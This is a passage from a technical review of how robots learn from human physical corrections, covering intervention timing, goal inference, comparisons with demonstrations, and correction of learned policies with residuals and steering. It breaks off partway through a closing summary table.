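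*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how people judge what a robot has learned from changes in its behaviour, and notes that they may expect it not to make the same mistake twice. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people adapt their feedback to what the learner currently does, for example by giving less praise for a good action once it has become a habit. In online learning, the robot improves while people are correcting it, and the Yale study can't show how their corrections would change as it does.

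In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that was actually learning, though only in simulation. Eight people supervised it through three manipulation tasks. The researchers then used a separately trained reference model to estimate how good the robot's position was at each moment. The quality of a single action hardly distinguished the moments when people took over from those when they didn't. Recent progress distinguished them better, because people tended to step in after the robot had stopped getting closer to success.

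This fits poorly with the idea that people respond to each error as it happens. Their corrections may also be of limited value, since people's actions after stepping in were often worse than the reference model's and did not consistently improve the robot's position.

A supervisor's experience also affects when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and stepped in once per recording. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot more time to free itself. An early correction can therefore mean that the robot is doing badly, that it usually does well, or that the person is inexperienced.

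### Using the moment of intervention

If the timing of a correction depends on what the person wants, the robot can use it as evidence of their goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, published in February 2026, tests this on 3,585 corrections from 120 people who worked with the same block-placing robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald first trained a neural network to predict whether and when someone would step in. At each moment, the network received seven features of the robot's motion, including its distance from the goal, how directly it was heading there and how legible its path was.

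The network predicted corrections better than a version given only the path's efficiency, the usual basis for noisily rational models. No single feature accounted for most of the improvement. Removing distance to the goal even improved predictions for all but the latest corrections, and the researchers suggest that people pay more attention to whether the robot moves as they expect. That is possible, but removing a feature can also help a network simply by reducing overfitting.

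The researchers then reversed the prediction to infer the goal. Suppose the arm carries a red block past the red hole and on towards the green one, and the person grabs it just after it passes red. Someone who wanted the green hole would have had no reason to act then, so the timing favours red. The robot combines this with where she grips the arm and which way she first moves it:

P(goal | correction) ∝ P(timing | goal)^α × P(grip and direction | goal)^(1−α)

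The researchers set α to 0.8, which gives timing most of the weight. If the timing favours red by 3 to 1 and the first movement favours green by 2 to 1, the combined odds are about 2.1 to 1 for red, a probability of 68%.

For corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, combining timing with grip and direction located the goal better than either source alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the combination did worse than grip and direction alone. By then people usually took hold of the arm close to the goal, so timing added little.

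Timing also gave no benefit once the robot could use the point where the person let go, because people usually let go very near the correct hole. The benefit is therefore that the robot can guess where the person is taking the block before they get there. Timing may be more useful in tasks where the end of a correction doesn't reveal its purpose, such as when a person pushes a mug lower and lets go in mid-air.

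### Turning one correction into many comparisons

Wang and Fitzgerald returned to these data in November 2026 with a method that also uses what the robot did before the person stepped in. They kept the 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's path, so that each had enough motion before and after the person stepped in. They then converted each correction into pairs of situations, one better than the other, and trained a value function to rank the better one higher.

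The researchers used the motion after the intervention in the usual way, as evidence that the person preferred the corrected path to the planned one. They compared the two paths either as wholes or at 30 matching points.

They tested two assumptions about how the person judged the robot's motion before she intervened. In the first, the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to her until she acts, so each moment is better than the next. In the second, the behaviour improves up to some peak and then gets worse. The peak is hidden, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and updating the value function.

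The researchers could compare each moment either with just the next one or with every later one. For a stretch of 100 moments, the first option gives 99 pairs and the second gives 4,950. Comparing neighbouring moments mostly worked better, perhaps because a person who steps in has noticed a recent decline but has no settled ranking of all the earlier moments.

The researchers also compared small neural networks with linear value functions, which add up weighted features as most of the online methods do. The table shows the error in inferring the goal, measured as the KL divergence between the robot's probabilities and a target distribution centred on the true goal, where zero would be perfect.

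| Pairs used for training | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as wholes | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Corrected path over planned path, point by point | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Each moment better than the next | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| Improvement to a peak, then decline | 2.57 | 0.24 |

A linear function gives a feature the same weight everywhere, but a network can learn that heading straight for the hole matters a great deal when the block is far away and hardly at all when the block is directly above it. The result does not mean that an arm carrying a mug should switch to a network, because Wang and Fitzgerald had up to 525 corrections for training, while the arm may get only a few pushes per trip. They also gave the model the true goal of each training trial, which a robot in someone's home would not have.

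Point-by-point comparisons after the intervention worked very well for finding the goal. The steady-decline pairs were best at forecasting how soon a correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point pairs. A model with a separate value function for each kind of pair did well on both tasks, but was not significantly better than the best single model on either. The forecasts covered only trials in which someone stepped in, so they show how well the model predicts the timing of corrections that do occur.

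The combined model also worked on people whose corrections were not in its training data, with no significant loss on either task. A baseline adapted from *MILE* (2025), a model of when and how people intervene, became significantly worse at inferring the goals of new people. All the participants came from one university community and did the same task, so this is a fairly mild test of generalisation.

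Both 2026 papers analyse recorded corrections. Neither method has yet changed a robot's behaviour while someone was correcting it, so it is unknown whether either would reduce how much people have to push the robot. If one did, people would step in at different times as the robot improved, and the models might need retraining.

### How much silence tells the robot

Only 876 of the 3,585 corrections began in the first 90% of the robot's path, so about three-quarters came in the last 10%. Silence before then is therefore weak evidence of approval. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be heading for the right hole or the wrong one, and nobody has touched it in the first 90% of its path. If people always leave a correct robot alone, and about 76% of those who will correct a wrong one have yet to do so, the chance that it is heading for the right hole rises only from 50% to 57%.

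Silence through the whole trial is much better evidence, and raises the chance to between 90% and 97%, based on the published rates of missed corrections. People could wait in this task because there was no penalty for moving a block at the last second. They would probably act sooner if the arm were about to carry coffee over a laptop, so early silence would be stronger evidence in that case.

The robot's record matters as well. If p is the share of trials in which it succeeds unaided, u the rate of needless corrections and m the rate of missed ones, then

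P(success | no correction) = p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)m]

With the published mistake rates, 99% of untouched trials were successes for the competent robot and 74% for the incompetent one. With the missed-correction rates swapped, the figures are 96% and 92%. In both cases, a supervisor's silence is weaker evidence of success for the incompetent robot, mainly because that robot fails more often. Wang and colleagues instead advise designers to be more wary of silence when a robot is highly competent. They base this advice on the published shares of untouched failures, which conflict with their other figures. The difference between the robots was also no longer significant once they left out the first four trials (p = 0.054).

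A robot can't estimate its success rate by counting every trial without an intervention as a success. Each failure that people missed would raise the estimate, and the robot would then treat the next lack of intervention as stronger evidence that it had succeeded. It needs an independent check, such as a camera that shows whether the block is in the right hole. No such check exists for a preference about how high to carry a mug, which is a good reason for the online rule to learn nothing when people don't intervene.

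Designers can also influence what silence means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which some trainers were told that the agent would take their silence as praise, and others that it would take silence as criticism. The trainers changed how they used silence, and the agent performed well only if it interpreted silence accordingly. The owner of a new robot arm could likewise be told that the arm will keep carrying her mug at this height unless she moves it.

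## Corrections compared with demonstrations and other teaching

What a person's silence tells a robot depends on what she could have done instead, and the same goes for anything she does to teach it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general model of teaching on this idea. They treat demonstrations, pushes, instructions and even presses of the off switch as choices from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to better trajectories. To learn from a choice, the robot needs the set of options C and a grounding function ψ, which gives the trajectory that each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses c* is then

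P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

Here r is her reward function, the sum runs over all the options, and β is how consistently she acts on her preferences. This is the noisily rational model again, but the options depend on the kind of teaching.

| Teaching | Her options | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could show | That trajectory |
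| Push | Every displacement of the arm | The robot's plan, bent through the new point |
| Preference | The two trajectories the robot shows her | The one she picks |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | The plan so far and then standing still, or the whole plan |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | Any trajectory that obeys it |

### One cup of coffee, taught two ways

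Suppose a person wants her coffee carried low and set down on a coaster. The robot plans to carry it high and set it on the coaster. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to her caring about the height and, independently, 0.5 to her caring about the coaster. Each thing she cares about is worth one point if the robot gets it right, and β is 2.

If a person demonstrates the robot arm's whole movement, she can choose a high or low path and end it on the coaster or on bare wood, which gives her four options. If she instead pushes the arm down partway through the movement, the path keeps its original end point, so she can only choose between high and low.

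| | Chance she cares about height | Chance she cares about the coaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 50% | 50% |
| After a low demonstration ending on the coaster | 64% | 64% |
| After a push down | 64% | 50% |

Someone who cares about height would choose the low path 88% of the time, and someone who doesn't would choose it half the time, so the first column rises to 64% for both kinds of teaching. Only the demonstration gives evidence about the coaster. Jeon and colleagues found the same difference in a small grid world with a rug, where a correction taught the robot nothing about the goal because every corrected path ended at the goal.

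The narrower evidence from a push can be an advantage. The person may have put the mug on the coaster during her demonstration only because it had to go somewhere, but the robot would still have become more confident that she cares about coasters. It can't make that mistake with the push, because it doesn't treat the destination as her choice.

For a demonstration, she also has to guide the arm through the whole trip. According to *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), people often find kinesthetic teaching more intuitive than controlling an arm remotely, but it takes extra time and physical effort. The robot may then have to replay the motion to work out the motor actions and to record camera images without the person's hand in the way.

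### Guessing the options

The robot doesn't know which options a person was choosing among when she pushed it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Suppose there are three possible heights and she pushes the mug from the high path to the middle one. The robot is considering two objectives: "the lower the better", which gives the high, middle and low paths 0, 1 and 2 points, and "the middle is best", which gives them 0, 1 and 0. If the robot assumes all three heights were options and β = 1, her push lowers the probability of "the lower the better" from 50% to 30%, because she apparently passed up the low path.

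If her only options were the old path and the new one, the chance would stay at 50%, because the middle path beats the high one by the same margin under both objectives. Jeon and colleagues use this narrower set for the improved trajectories of coactive learning. For pushes, they use the full set and omit the original online method's effort penalty. A penalty of one point for each step down would raise the chance from 30% to 42%, because she may have stopped at the middle path to avoid more pushing.

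When a person teaches in several ways, the robot can multiply the probabilities of her choices, as it does with separate pushes. It can also learn from her choice of teaching method, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. For example, someone who hits the off switch instead of nudging the arm probably thinks a nudge wouldn't be enough.

### Turning every signal into a comparison

The robot in the coffee example still needs features for height and coasters. Mehta and Losey removed this requirement in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their reward function is a neural network that scores each state directly from inputs such as the positions of the arm and nearby objects. A trajectory's reward R is the sum of its states' scores.

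The network learns from pairs of trajectories in which one should score higher. To make such pairs from a demonstration, the robot adds random smooth bends to it, using the same kind of matrix that spreads a push along a path. It assumes that the person's demonstration is better than each bent version, and trains the network to raise the probability that she would choose it. Jeon and colleagues' formula gives this probability, with two options and β = 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, summed over all the pairs. If the network scores her path 1 and the bent path 0, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31.

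A correction tells the robot that the corrected segment should rank above both the segment it had planned and randomly deformed versions of the corrected segment. When a person ranks whole trajectories instead, the robot uses only the pairs she ranked, because the trajectory she prefers may still be poor and so may not be better than random deformations of it.

Treating a correction as better than the random bends around it is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, someone wanted her mug at 10 centimetres but got tired of pushing at 25, so the robot would wrongly rank 25 above nearby lower paths. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that their method assumes people's inputs are right on average and can fail if those inputs are persistently biased.

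The robot trains three networks on the same data from different random starting points. To ask for a preference, it looks for two trajectories that the networks rank confidently but in different orders. If two networks predict with certainty that the first trajectory is better and the third predicts the opposite with certainty, the answer gives 0.92 bits of information. If all three give the trajectories equal odds, the answer gives no information, because either answer would fit all three networks equally well.

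The robot searches for the trajectory with the highest total score from the three networks, with the start and, if known, the goal fixed. A standard numerical optimiser does this without the physical trial and error of reinforcement learning, which could be slow or dangerous next to a person. The robot starts using the new reward on its next attempt, so a correction does not change the objective during the current one.

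### Six inputs per robot

Mehta and Losey had 15 simulated people teach a Franka arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each version of the method received six inputs. The version with two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences had significantly lower regret than any version with only one or two kinds of input. It also did about as well as a method that was based on Jeon and colleagues' model and had all the right features (p = 0.548).

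Six corrections led to lower regret than six demonstrations, even though a correction covers only part of the motion. According to Mehta and Losey, this is because the simulated people could aim each correction at what the robot was still doing wrong, but gave all their demonstrations before it had learned anything.

Fifteen people then taught the arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to a table, keeping away from the user, and scooping and pouring with a cup. They used the unified method and three alternatives.

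| Method | Inputs | Unified method had lower regret |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions | 6 demonstrations | On one task |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations | On all three tasks |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 preferences | On all three tasks |

Participants also rated the unified method as the best learner. They significantly preferred it to the second and third alternatives, but not to behaviour cloning, and did not find it significantly easier to teach than any of the alternatives. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes with the unified method or behaviour cloning and more than 15 with the others. This difference may have affected the preferences.

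The learning method and the kinds of input changed together, so these results can't show how much the two corrections contributed. Participants could have used corrections with the first two alternatives in the table, but after two demonstrations those robots were still so far from the intended task that people chose to keep demonstrating it from start to finish. A push is an easy way to fix a nearly correct motion, but it helps little when most of the motion is wrong.

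### What the network gives up

Another simulation compared the unified method with coactive learning and with the feature-trace method from an earlier section. Each robot received one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robots had all the relevant features, the unified method matched the other two on a table task but did worse than both on keeping a cup upright. When the robots had no features, the unified method beat both on all three tasks, even though the feature-trace method also received ten traces for each missing feature.

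Even with one feature missing, the method that uses a list of features did better than the network on most comparisons. The network has to learn from the corrections which parts of its input matter, so a designer who is confident in the list has good reason to use it.

Missing features also impair learning when nobody pushes the robot. In another test, 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference questions. A feature-based method that lacked one of three features got worse with more answers, because it attributed the answers to the two features it had.

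### Letting the robot choose how to learn

Jeon and colleagues found in their tests that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons between trajectories were best later, for fine-tuning. A robot could therefore ask for whichever kind of teaching would help most at the time. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that makes this choice before every question. The robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction to a proposed trajectory, a preference between two trajectories, or a yes or no. For each type, the algorithm finds the question whose answer should most reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights, and then picks the best of the four.

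The tests used four simulated domains, including landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. In the three where demonstrations were available, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for preferences. It asked for corrections only in the domain without demonstrations, where they made up the first 14 to 18 of its 20 questions.

This is evidence against having robots request corrections, but it doesn't show how useful corrections are when people volunteer them. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a correction as evidence only that the new trajectory is better than the old one, which is the narrower of the two interpretations above. Their simulated teacher also had an ideal answer to every question, and their method cannot use the timing of a person's decision to step in.

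The algorithm can also account for the teacher's effort by dividing the expected information by the logarithm of an effort score. Fitzgerald and colleagues used example scores, rather than measured ones, of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a yes-or-no answer. Because of the logarithm, a demonstration has to provide only about 11% more information than a correction to be chosen over it, although its effort score is a third higher. With these scores, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions.

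Choosing among types of question helped most when the robot always started from the same position. A second demonstration from that position mostly repeats the first, but the robot can still learn something by proposing a new path and asking about it.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also edit the environment instead of the robot's path, as Ngui and colleagues did when they moved a laptop. The person rearranges objects until the robot's motion is acceptable. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the person chooses among arrangements of the room, each of which represents the same path through a different scene.

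The robot needs suitable inputs to learn from these edits. The feature-trace method, which receives the absolute positions of objects, could not learn from them properly. Ngui and colleagues' most consistent model uses each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving a laptop 20 centimetres left is equivalent to moving the hand 20 centimetres right. This model learned to avoid the laptop about equally well from either kind of correction. Two other models, which infer the relations between objects on their own, learned to avoid much too wide an area when trained on edits.

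Those two models did better when the preference depended on what the robot was carrying. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one, and the models learned the closed-cup exception almost perfectly. However, this result came from moving the robot, so it supports giving the robot information about objects' properties more than it supports editing the scene.

People make the edits in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects. They can put the arm somewhere dangerous or swap a full cup for an empty one without risk. But they have to stop and put on a headset, so the effort of an edit is closer to that of a demonstration than to that of a quick push.

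### Direct comparisons with demonstrations

Researchers could test whether corrections are better than demonstrations by having people teach the same robot the same task in both ways, with the same learning method, and recording accuracy, time, effort and preference. Such comparisons are rare. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) noted in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* that researchers had said little about how different kinds of teaching compare or how to choose among them.

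In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons taught a seven-jointed Kuka arm to deliver a cup upright and to clean a whiteboard. They used five inputs each time and varied how many were kinesthetic demonstrations and how many corrections. The robot learned what share of its time the arm should spend at different positions or angles. It treated the path after a push as a good example and, in some versions, the motion the push interrupted as a bad one.

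After five demonstrations, the robot still tilted the cup by more than 20 degrees. One demonstration and four corrections reduced the tilt by over 30%, or by nearly 50% when the robot also learned from the bad examples. The best version with four corrections left about half as much writing on the whiteboard as five demonstrations did.

The researchers did the teaching themselves, and a robot that tilts a cup by 20 degrees after five demonstrations is a weak baseline. As in Mehta and Losey's simulation, only the corrections responded to the robot's attempts, so the benefit may have come from seeing the robot's mistakes rather than from pushing it. To separate the two effects, a person could watch each attempt and then give a new demonstration.

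Pang and colleagues measured effort in a separate study, but only for corrections. Eight people corrected preset errors in three tasks. After the first two trials, the robot's online updates generally reduced the time they spent correcting. In runs without updates, they spent about as long correcting motions that had no error as motions that did, perhaps because they had come to expect mistakes. Such needless corrections would add to the effort of teaching by pushing.

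Better evidence about effort comes from a study that didn't involve physical contact with a robot. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 72 people teach a simulated lunar lander online and another 72 label images. People taught the lander by flying it themselves, marking the best part of a flight, choosing between two flights, or giving a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Marking part of a flight took longer than flying and felt harder and more frustrating. Participants ranked flying first and marking last.

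Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category as marking because both require a person to find the part of a motion that matters. A smaller input may therefore not always be easier to give. But someone pushing a mug down can act as soon as she sees the problem, without studying a recording, so the result may not apply to pushes.

In another study, replacing most demonstrations with preference questions also did not make teaching feel significantly easier. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes how people taught a Fetch robot, which they controlled from a keyboard, either with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 preference questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that participants preferred the method with questions and rated the resulting robot performance higher, but did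 not find the robot significantly easier to use.

The table lists the studies that compared demonstrations with corrections or something close to them.

| Study | Teachers | Held constant | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey, simulation | 15 simulated people | Robot, task and learner | Accuracy |
| Mehta and Losey, user study | 15 people | Robot and task | Accuracy, total time, ease, preference |
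| Pang and colleagues | The researchers | Robot, task and learner | Accuracy |
| Koppol and colleagues | 144 people online | Task; no robot or learner | Time, mental effort, preference |

None of these studies compared teaching methods using the same robot, task and learner with recruited people as the teachers. The claim that corrections teach a robot more accurately for the same number of inputs therefore rests on tests with simulated people and with researchers who had designed the method. A single push plausibly takes less effort than other teaching, but these studies did not test whether corrections take less effort over a whole task.

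People may need both demonstrations and corrections to teach fast motions. *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (Mészáros, Franzese and Kober, 2021) presents a method for teaching a Franka arm to grab an object without stopping. This is hard to demonstrate by hand because the person has to control the arm's movement, its angle and the gripper at the same time. Instead, the person gives a slow kinesthetic demonstration, then speeds up or reshapes parts of the motion while the robot performs it. This lets her teach movements she could not physically demonstrate. She makes these corrections with a joystick because touching a fast-moving arm can be unsafe and the robot may be unable to tell a deliberate push from a disturbance.

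## Correcting learned policies instead of reward weights

The robots in the earlier sections mostly score possible paths and follow the best one. Many current robots instead run a policy, a neural network, usually trained on human demonstrations, that takes in camera images and joint positions and directly outputs the arm's next movements. Such a robot has no reward weights, such as one on closeness to the table, that a push could raise.

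A push can still change which of the policy's possible movements the robot makes. It can also provide data for retraining the policy, or help train a residual, which is a small correction the robot adds to the policy's output.

Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *FlowDAgger* that in most modern systems, the network turns random noise into movements. Different noise can produce different movements from the same image, so a robot facing a bowl and a closed microwave might pick up the bowl on one run and open the microwave on the next.

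### Steering without retraining

Yanwei Wang, Lirui Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, used this variety to steer a policy without changing its network's weights. A person could click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path or move the arm by hand. When she moved the arm, the robot replaced the start of its planned movement with hers and generated the rest from where she left the arm.

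A click instead pulls the movement towards the chosen point while the network is still generating the movement. Suppose the policy reaches for the left bowl 60% of the time, the right bowl 40% of the time, and never for the gap between them. The person clicks in the gap, nearer the right bowl, and the click alone would give the left bowl 10%, the gap 60% and the right bowl 30%. Simple guidance roughly averages the two sets of probabilities, so the arm reaches for empty space 30% of the time. The researchers' preferred method, stochastic sampling, repeats the generation step several times at each noise level, which comes closer to multiplying them. Multiplying them exactly and rescaling to 100% would give the gap zero and the right bowl 67%.

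They tested this in a toy kitchen, with a policy trained on 120 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave or a sink. Users watched the arm begin a randomly chosen skill and tried to switch it to another.

| Method | Attempted the intended skill | Completed a valid skill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, simple guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
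| Moving the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Moving the arm by hand was the most reliable way to show the robot which skill the person wanted, but it also caused the most failures, probably because it left the arm in positions that the demonstrations had not covered. Clicks with simple guidance did no better than no steering, so the results don't show that clicking is better in general. The robot also had no equivalent of stochastic sampling for physical corrections. Yanwei Wang and colleagues left a formal user study for later.

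Steering takes effect immediately, but the robot doesn't learn from it. If the robot reaches for the wrong bowl the next day, the person has to steer it again, as with path deformation. A newer system, *RoboPrompt* (2026), turns sparse human guidance into a draft movement, which the frozen policy refines. The designer can adjust how far the policy may depart from the draft.

### Learning when and where to correct

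A residual can make a correction last. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), Singh, Caniot and colleagues describe Adaptive Residual Correction, or ARC, for policies that do most of a task well but fail at a step that needs precision. The robot's action is

a = a_base + g · Bz

where a_base is the frozen policy's action for the arm's seven joints. The gate g is 1 when the residual may act and 0 otherwise. B holds a few directions in which the joints may move together, and z says how far to move along each.

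People corrected the robot with a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller, rather than by pushing the arm. The policy kept running while the system added their adjustments to its actions. The researchers collected about 8 to 10 of these runs per task and used them only to learn the gate and the directions.

The gate is a classifier that predicts when a person is about to step in. It is trained on the five moments before each correction began, because nobody will be correcting the robot once it works alone. A classifier trained on moments during corrections never activated in ten unassisted runs, apparently because it had learned to recognise positions that only a person's correction produced. The gate trained on earlier moments activated in all ten. However, on the marker task described below, it predicted only 17 of 36 corrections that were not in its training data.

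**Where.** Suppose an arm has two joints, and a person corrects them by (2, 1) degrees on one run and (−4, −2) on another. Both corrections lie on the same line, so the robot needs to learn only one number, the distance along that line. To find such lines for seven joints, ARC computes

M = (1/N) Σ r rᵀ

where each r is one human correction, and keeps the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. It doesn't subtract the average correction first. If every correction were (2, 1), subtracting the average would leave nothing to learn from. Two or three directions were enough to capture 96% to 98% of the squared size of people's corrections.

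The robot then practises alone. On each run it picks one direction and a sign, and applies the same small offset whenever the gate is open. Reinforcement learning on the task reward determines which offsets help, and sets the sign and size of the final residual. The limits on the residual are based on the size of people's corrections, but the robot never tries to copy the corrections themselves.

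The researchers tested ARC on a Miroki humanoid robot after two rounds of practice. They compared it with the frozen policy and with a residual that used the same gate and was trained to imitate people's corrections.

| Task | Frozen policy | Imitating corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
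| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Total | 33% | 31% | 75% |

With 12 trials per task, the difference between 7 and 5 on the marker task could easily be due to chance, but the difference in the totals is convincing. The reason ARC did better is less clear, because the imitating residual could move all seven joints freely and also was not trained with a reward. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another imitator with ARC's directions and limits, but compared only its predictions, not its success rate. It reduced the error in predicting new human corrections only from 1.98 to 1.90 degrees, so there may have been too little data to imitate people well. The comparison also lacks a robot that learned from reward without human corrections, which would have shown how much the gate and directions contributed.

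The gate also depends on who trained it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in when they intervene, and the previous studies of intervention timing suggest that a gate trained by a novice would open earlier than one trained by an expert.

ARC's residual improves only after practice, but a residual trained beforehand can respond to feedback without further training. *ORPA* (Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) trained one on artificial errors, for example by shifting an object to the left and labelling the result "too left". When a person later gave such feedback, the residual adjusted the frozen policy's actions. Success on a cube-transfer task rose from 60% to about 92%.

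### Learning from forces during contact

A joint correction can show a robot where to move but not how hard to press. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), people pushed the arm itself in tasks where force matters. DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a standard method in which a robot runs its policy, an expert corrects it, and the corrections become training data.

The person holds a handle near the gripper and pushes while the policy keeps running. A steady push of 10 newtons moves the springy arm about a centimetre off the policy's path, so she can feel where the policy is moving the arm and gently adjust the motion. A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and a sensor records the contact forces.

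These recordings train a residual that outputs both a change in position and a target force. If a person presses a book against a shelf to make it stand and the robot records only where its fingers were, it may later move them to the same place and barely touch the book. The residual runs at 50 steps a second, while the original policy runs at one step a second, so the residual can react quickly to contact.

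The tasks were flipping books upright on a shelf and threading a belt around two pulleys. The original policies learned from 150 demonstrations per task, and each residual learned from 50 correction episodes. Each method was tested in 20 trials per task.

| Method | Books | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Residual with force, person pushes the running policy | 100% | 70% |
| Residual with force, person takes over completely | 55% | 40% |
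| Best method without force | 55% | 50% |

Having the person take over from the policy did worse because control passed abruptly between them, which put jerky movements into the data. Retraining the whole policy on the demonstrations and corrections together changed little because the demonstrations outweighed the corrections. Fine-tuning the policy on the corrections alone made it worse.

The best results are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues tried the residual with and without the original policy's action as an input, then reported whichever version did better on each task. With that input, the residual succeeded on 100% of the book trials but only 25% of the belt trials. Without it, the success rates were 75% and 70%. A designer who had to choose one version in advance would have done worse on one of the tasks.

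The arm yields to a push immediately, but the residual learns later, from all 50 episodes at once. When the researchers instead trained it after 20 episodes and again after every ten, people had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time. Frequent updates let a robot with a few reward weights improve during a trip, but here they made training unstable.

It may also be better to train a new policy on corrections than to store them in a residual. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) had a person guide individual fingers of a robot hand while the policy controlled the others. They then trained a new policy on the whole recorded motion, including the fingertip forces. Success at flipping two objects rose from 7 of 50 trials to 43 of 50. For one of the objects, collecting 30 usable recordings took 2.4 minutes of guidance, compared with 13.2 minutes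 for full kinesthetic demonstrations.

On the same object, the original policy succeeded in 4 of 25 trials, while two residual methods, one based on Xu and colleagues' work, succeeded in only 1 and 3. The ReDex researchers attribute this partly to having few corrections to learn from, and caution that the comparison was not tightly controlled.

### Learning from whether people step in

In both of those systems, the training data come mainly from what people did when they corrected the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* also learns from their decision to intervene or not. It assumes that a person compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort. For one such pair of actions, the probability that she intervenes is

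Φ(ln π(her action) − ln π(expected action) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, π is the probability that her own policy gives each action, and c is the effort of stepping in. The full model averages over the actions she might take and those she might expect. If her own action is nine times as likely under π as the one she expects from the robot, their log probabilities differ by 2.2. She then intervenes 88% of the time if c is 1 and 21% if c is 3.

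The robot has no direct access to the person's policy or her expectations, so it trains a network to estimate each. The network for her policy also controls the robot. Half of the training objective rewards predicting when she intervened, and the other half rewards matching her actions when she did. If the model predicted an 88% chance of intervention but she left the robot alone, training makes the action she expected more likely under the policy, or changes the estimate of what she expected.

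In a test on a real robot arm, one person used a game controller to take over while it tried to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The robot's initial policy could not do the task. After four rounds of three runs each, with training after every round, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary classifier did.

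Korkmaz and Bıyık note that their model uses only the current situation and assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. A person may also wait to see whether the robot recovers, and most corrections in the Yale block-placing study came late. A model like this could wrongly treat such waiting as approval unless c is set high enough.

### Side effects on other skills

Retraining a policy can damage skills unrelated to the correction, whereas raising the reward weight on closeness to the table leaves the robot's other weights unchanged. Murray and colleagues trained a large policy on a simulated hammer task, then tested it on five other tasks it had already mastered.

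| What the training changed | Hammer task | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 40% | 96% |
| All of the policy's weights | 80% | 2% |
| A small set of added weights | 68% | 30% |
| A residual | 56% | 69% |
| The starting noise | 84% | 88% |

The last row is the paper's own method, FlowDAgger. For each corrected action, it works backwards to find the noise that would have made the frozen policy produce that action. It then trains a small network to choose such noise in similar situations, so the steering lasts beyond the correction itself. On real robots, ten correction episodes raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%. But the method can't teach a movement that the frozen policy can't produce, and success at one of the five other skills still fell from 96% to 56%.

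The residual in that test could act at any moment. ARC's gate should limit such damage, since the robot follows the original policy exactly whenever the gate is closed, but Singh and colleagues did not test ARC on unrelated tasks. *FlowCorrect* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a small added module to match corrections where people gave them and stay close to the original policy elsewhere.

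Retraining can work well with more data. For *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections given by remote control. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures.

### What changes during the current attempt

Only some of these systems use a correction to change what the robot does by itself later in the same attempt.

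| System | During the current attempt | On later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Online weight update | Robot replans the rest of the path | Keeps the new weights, if the designer saves them |
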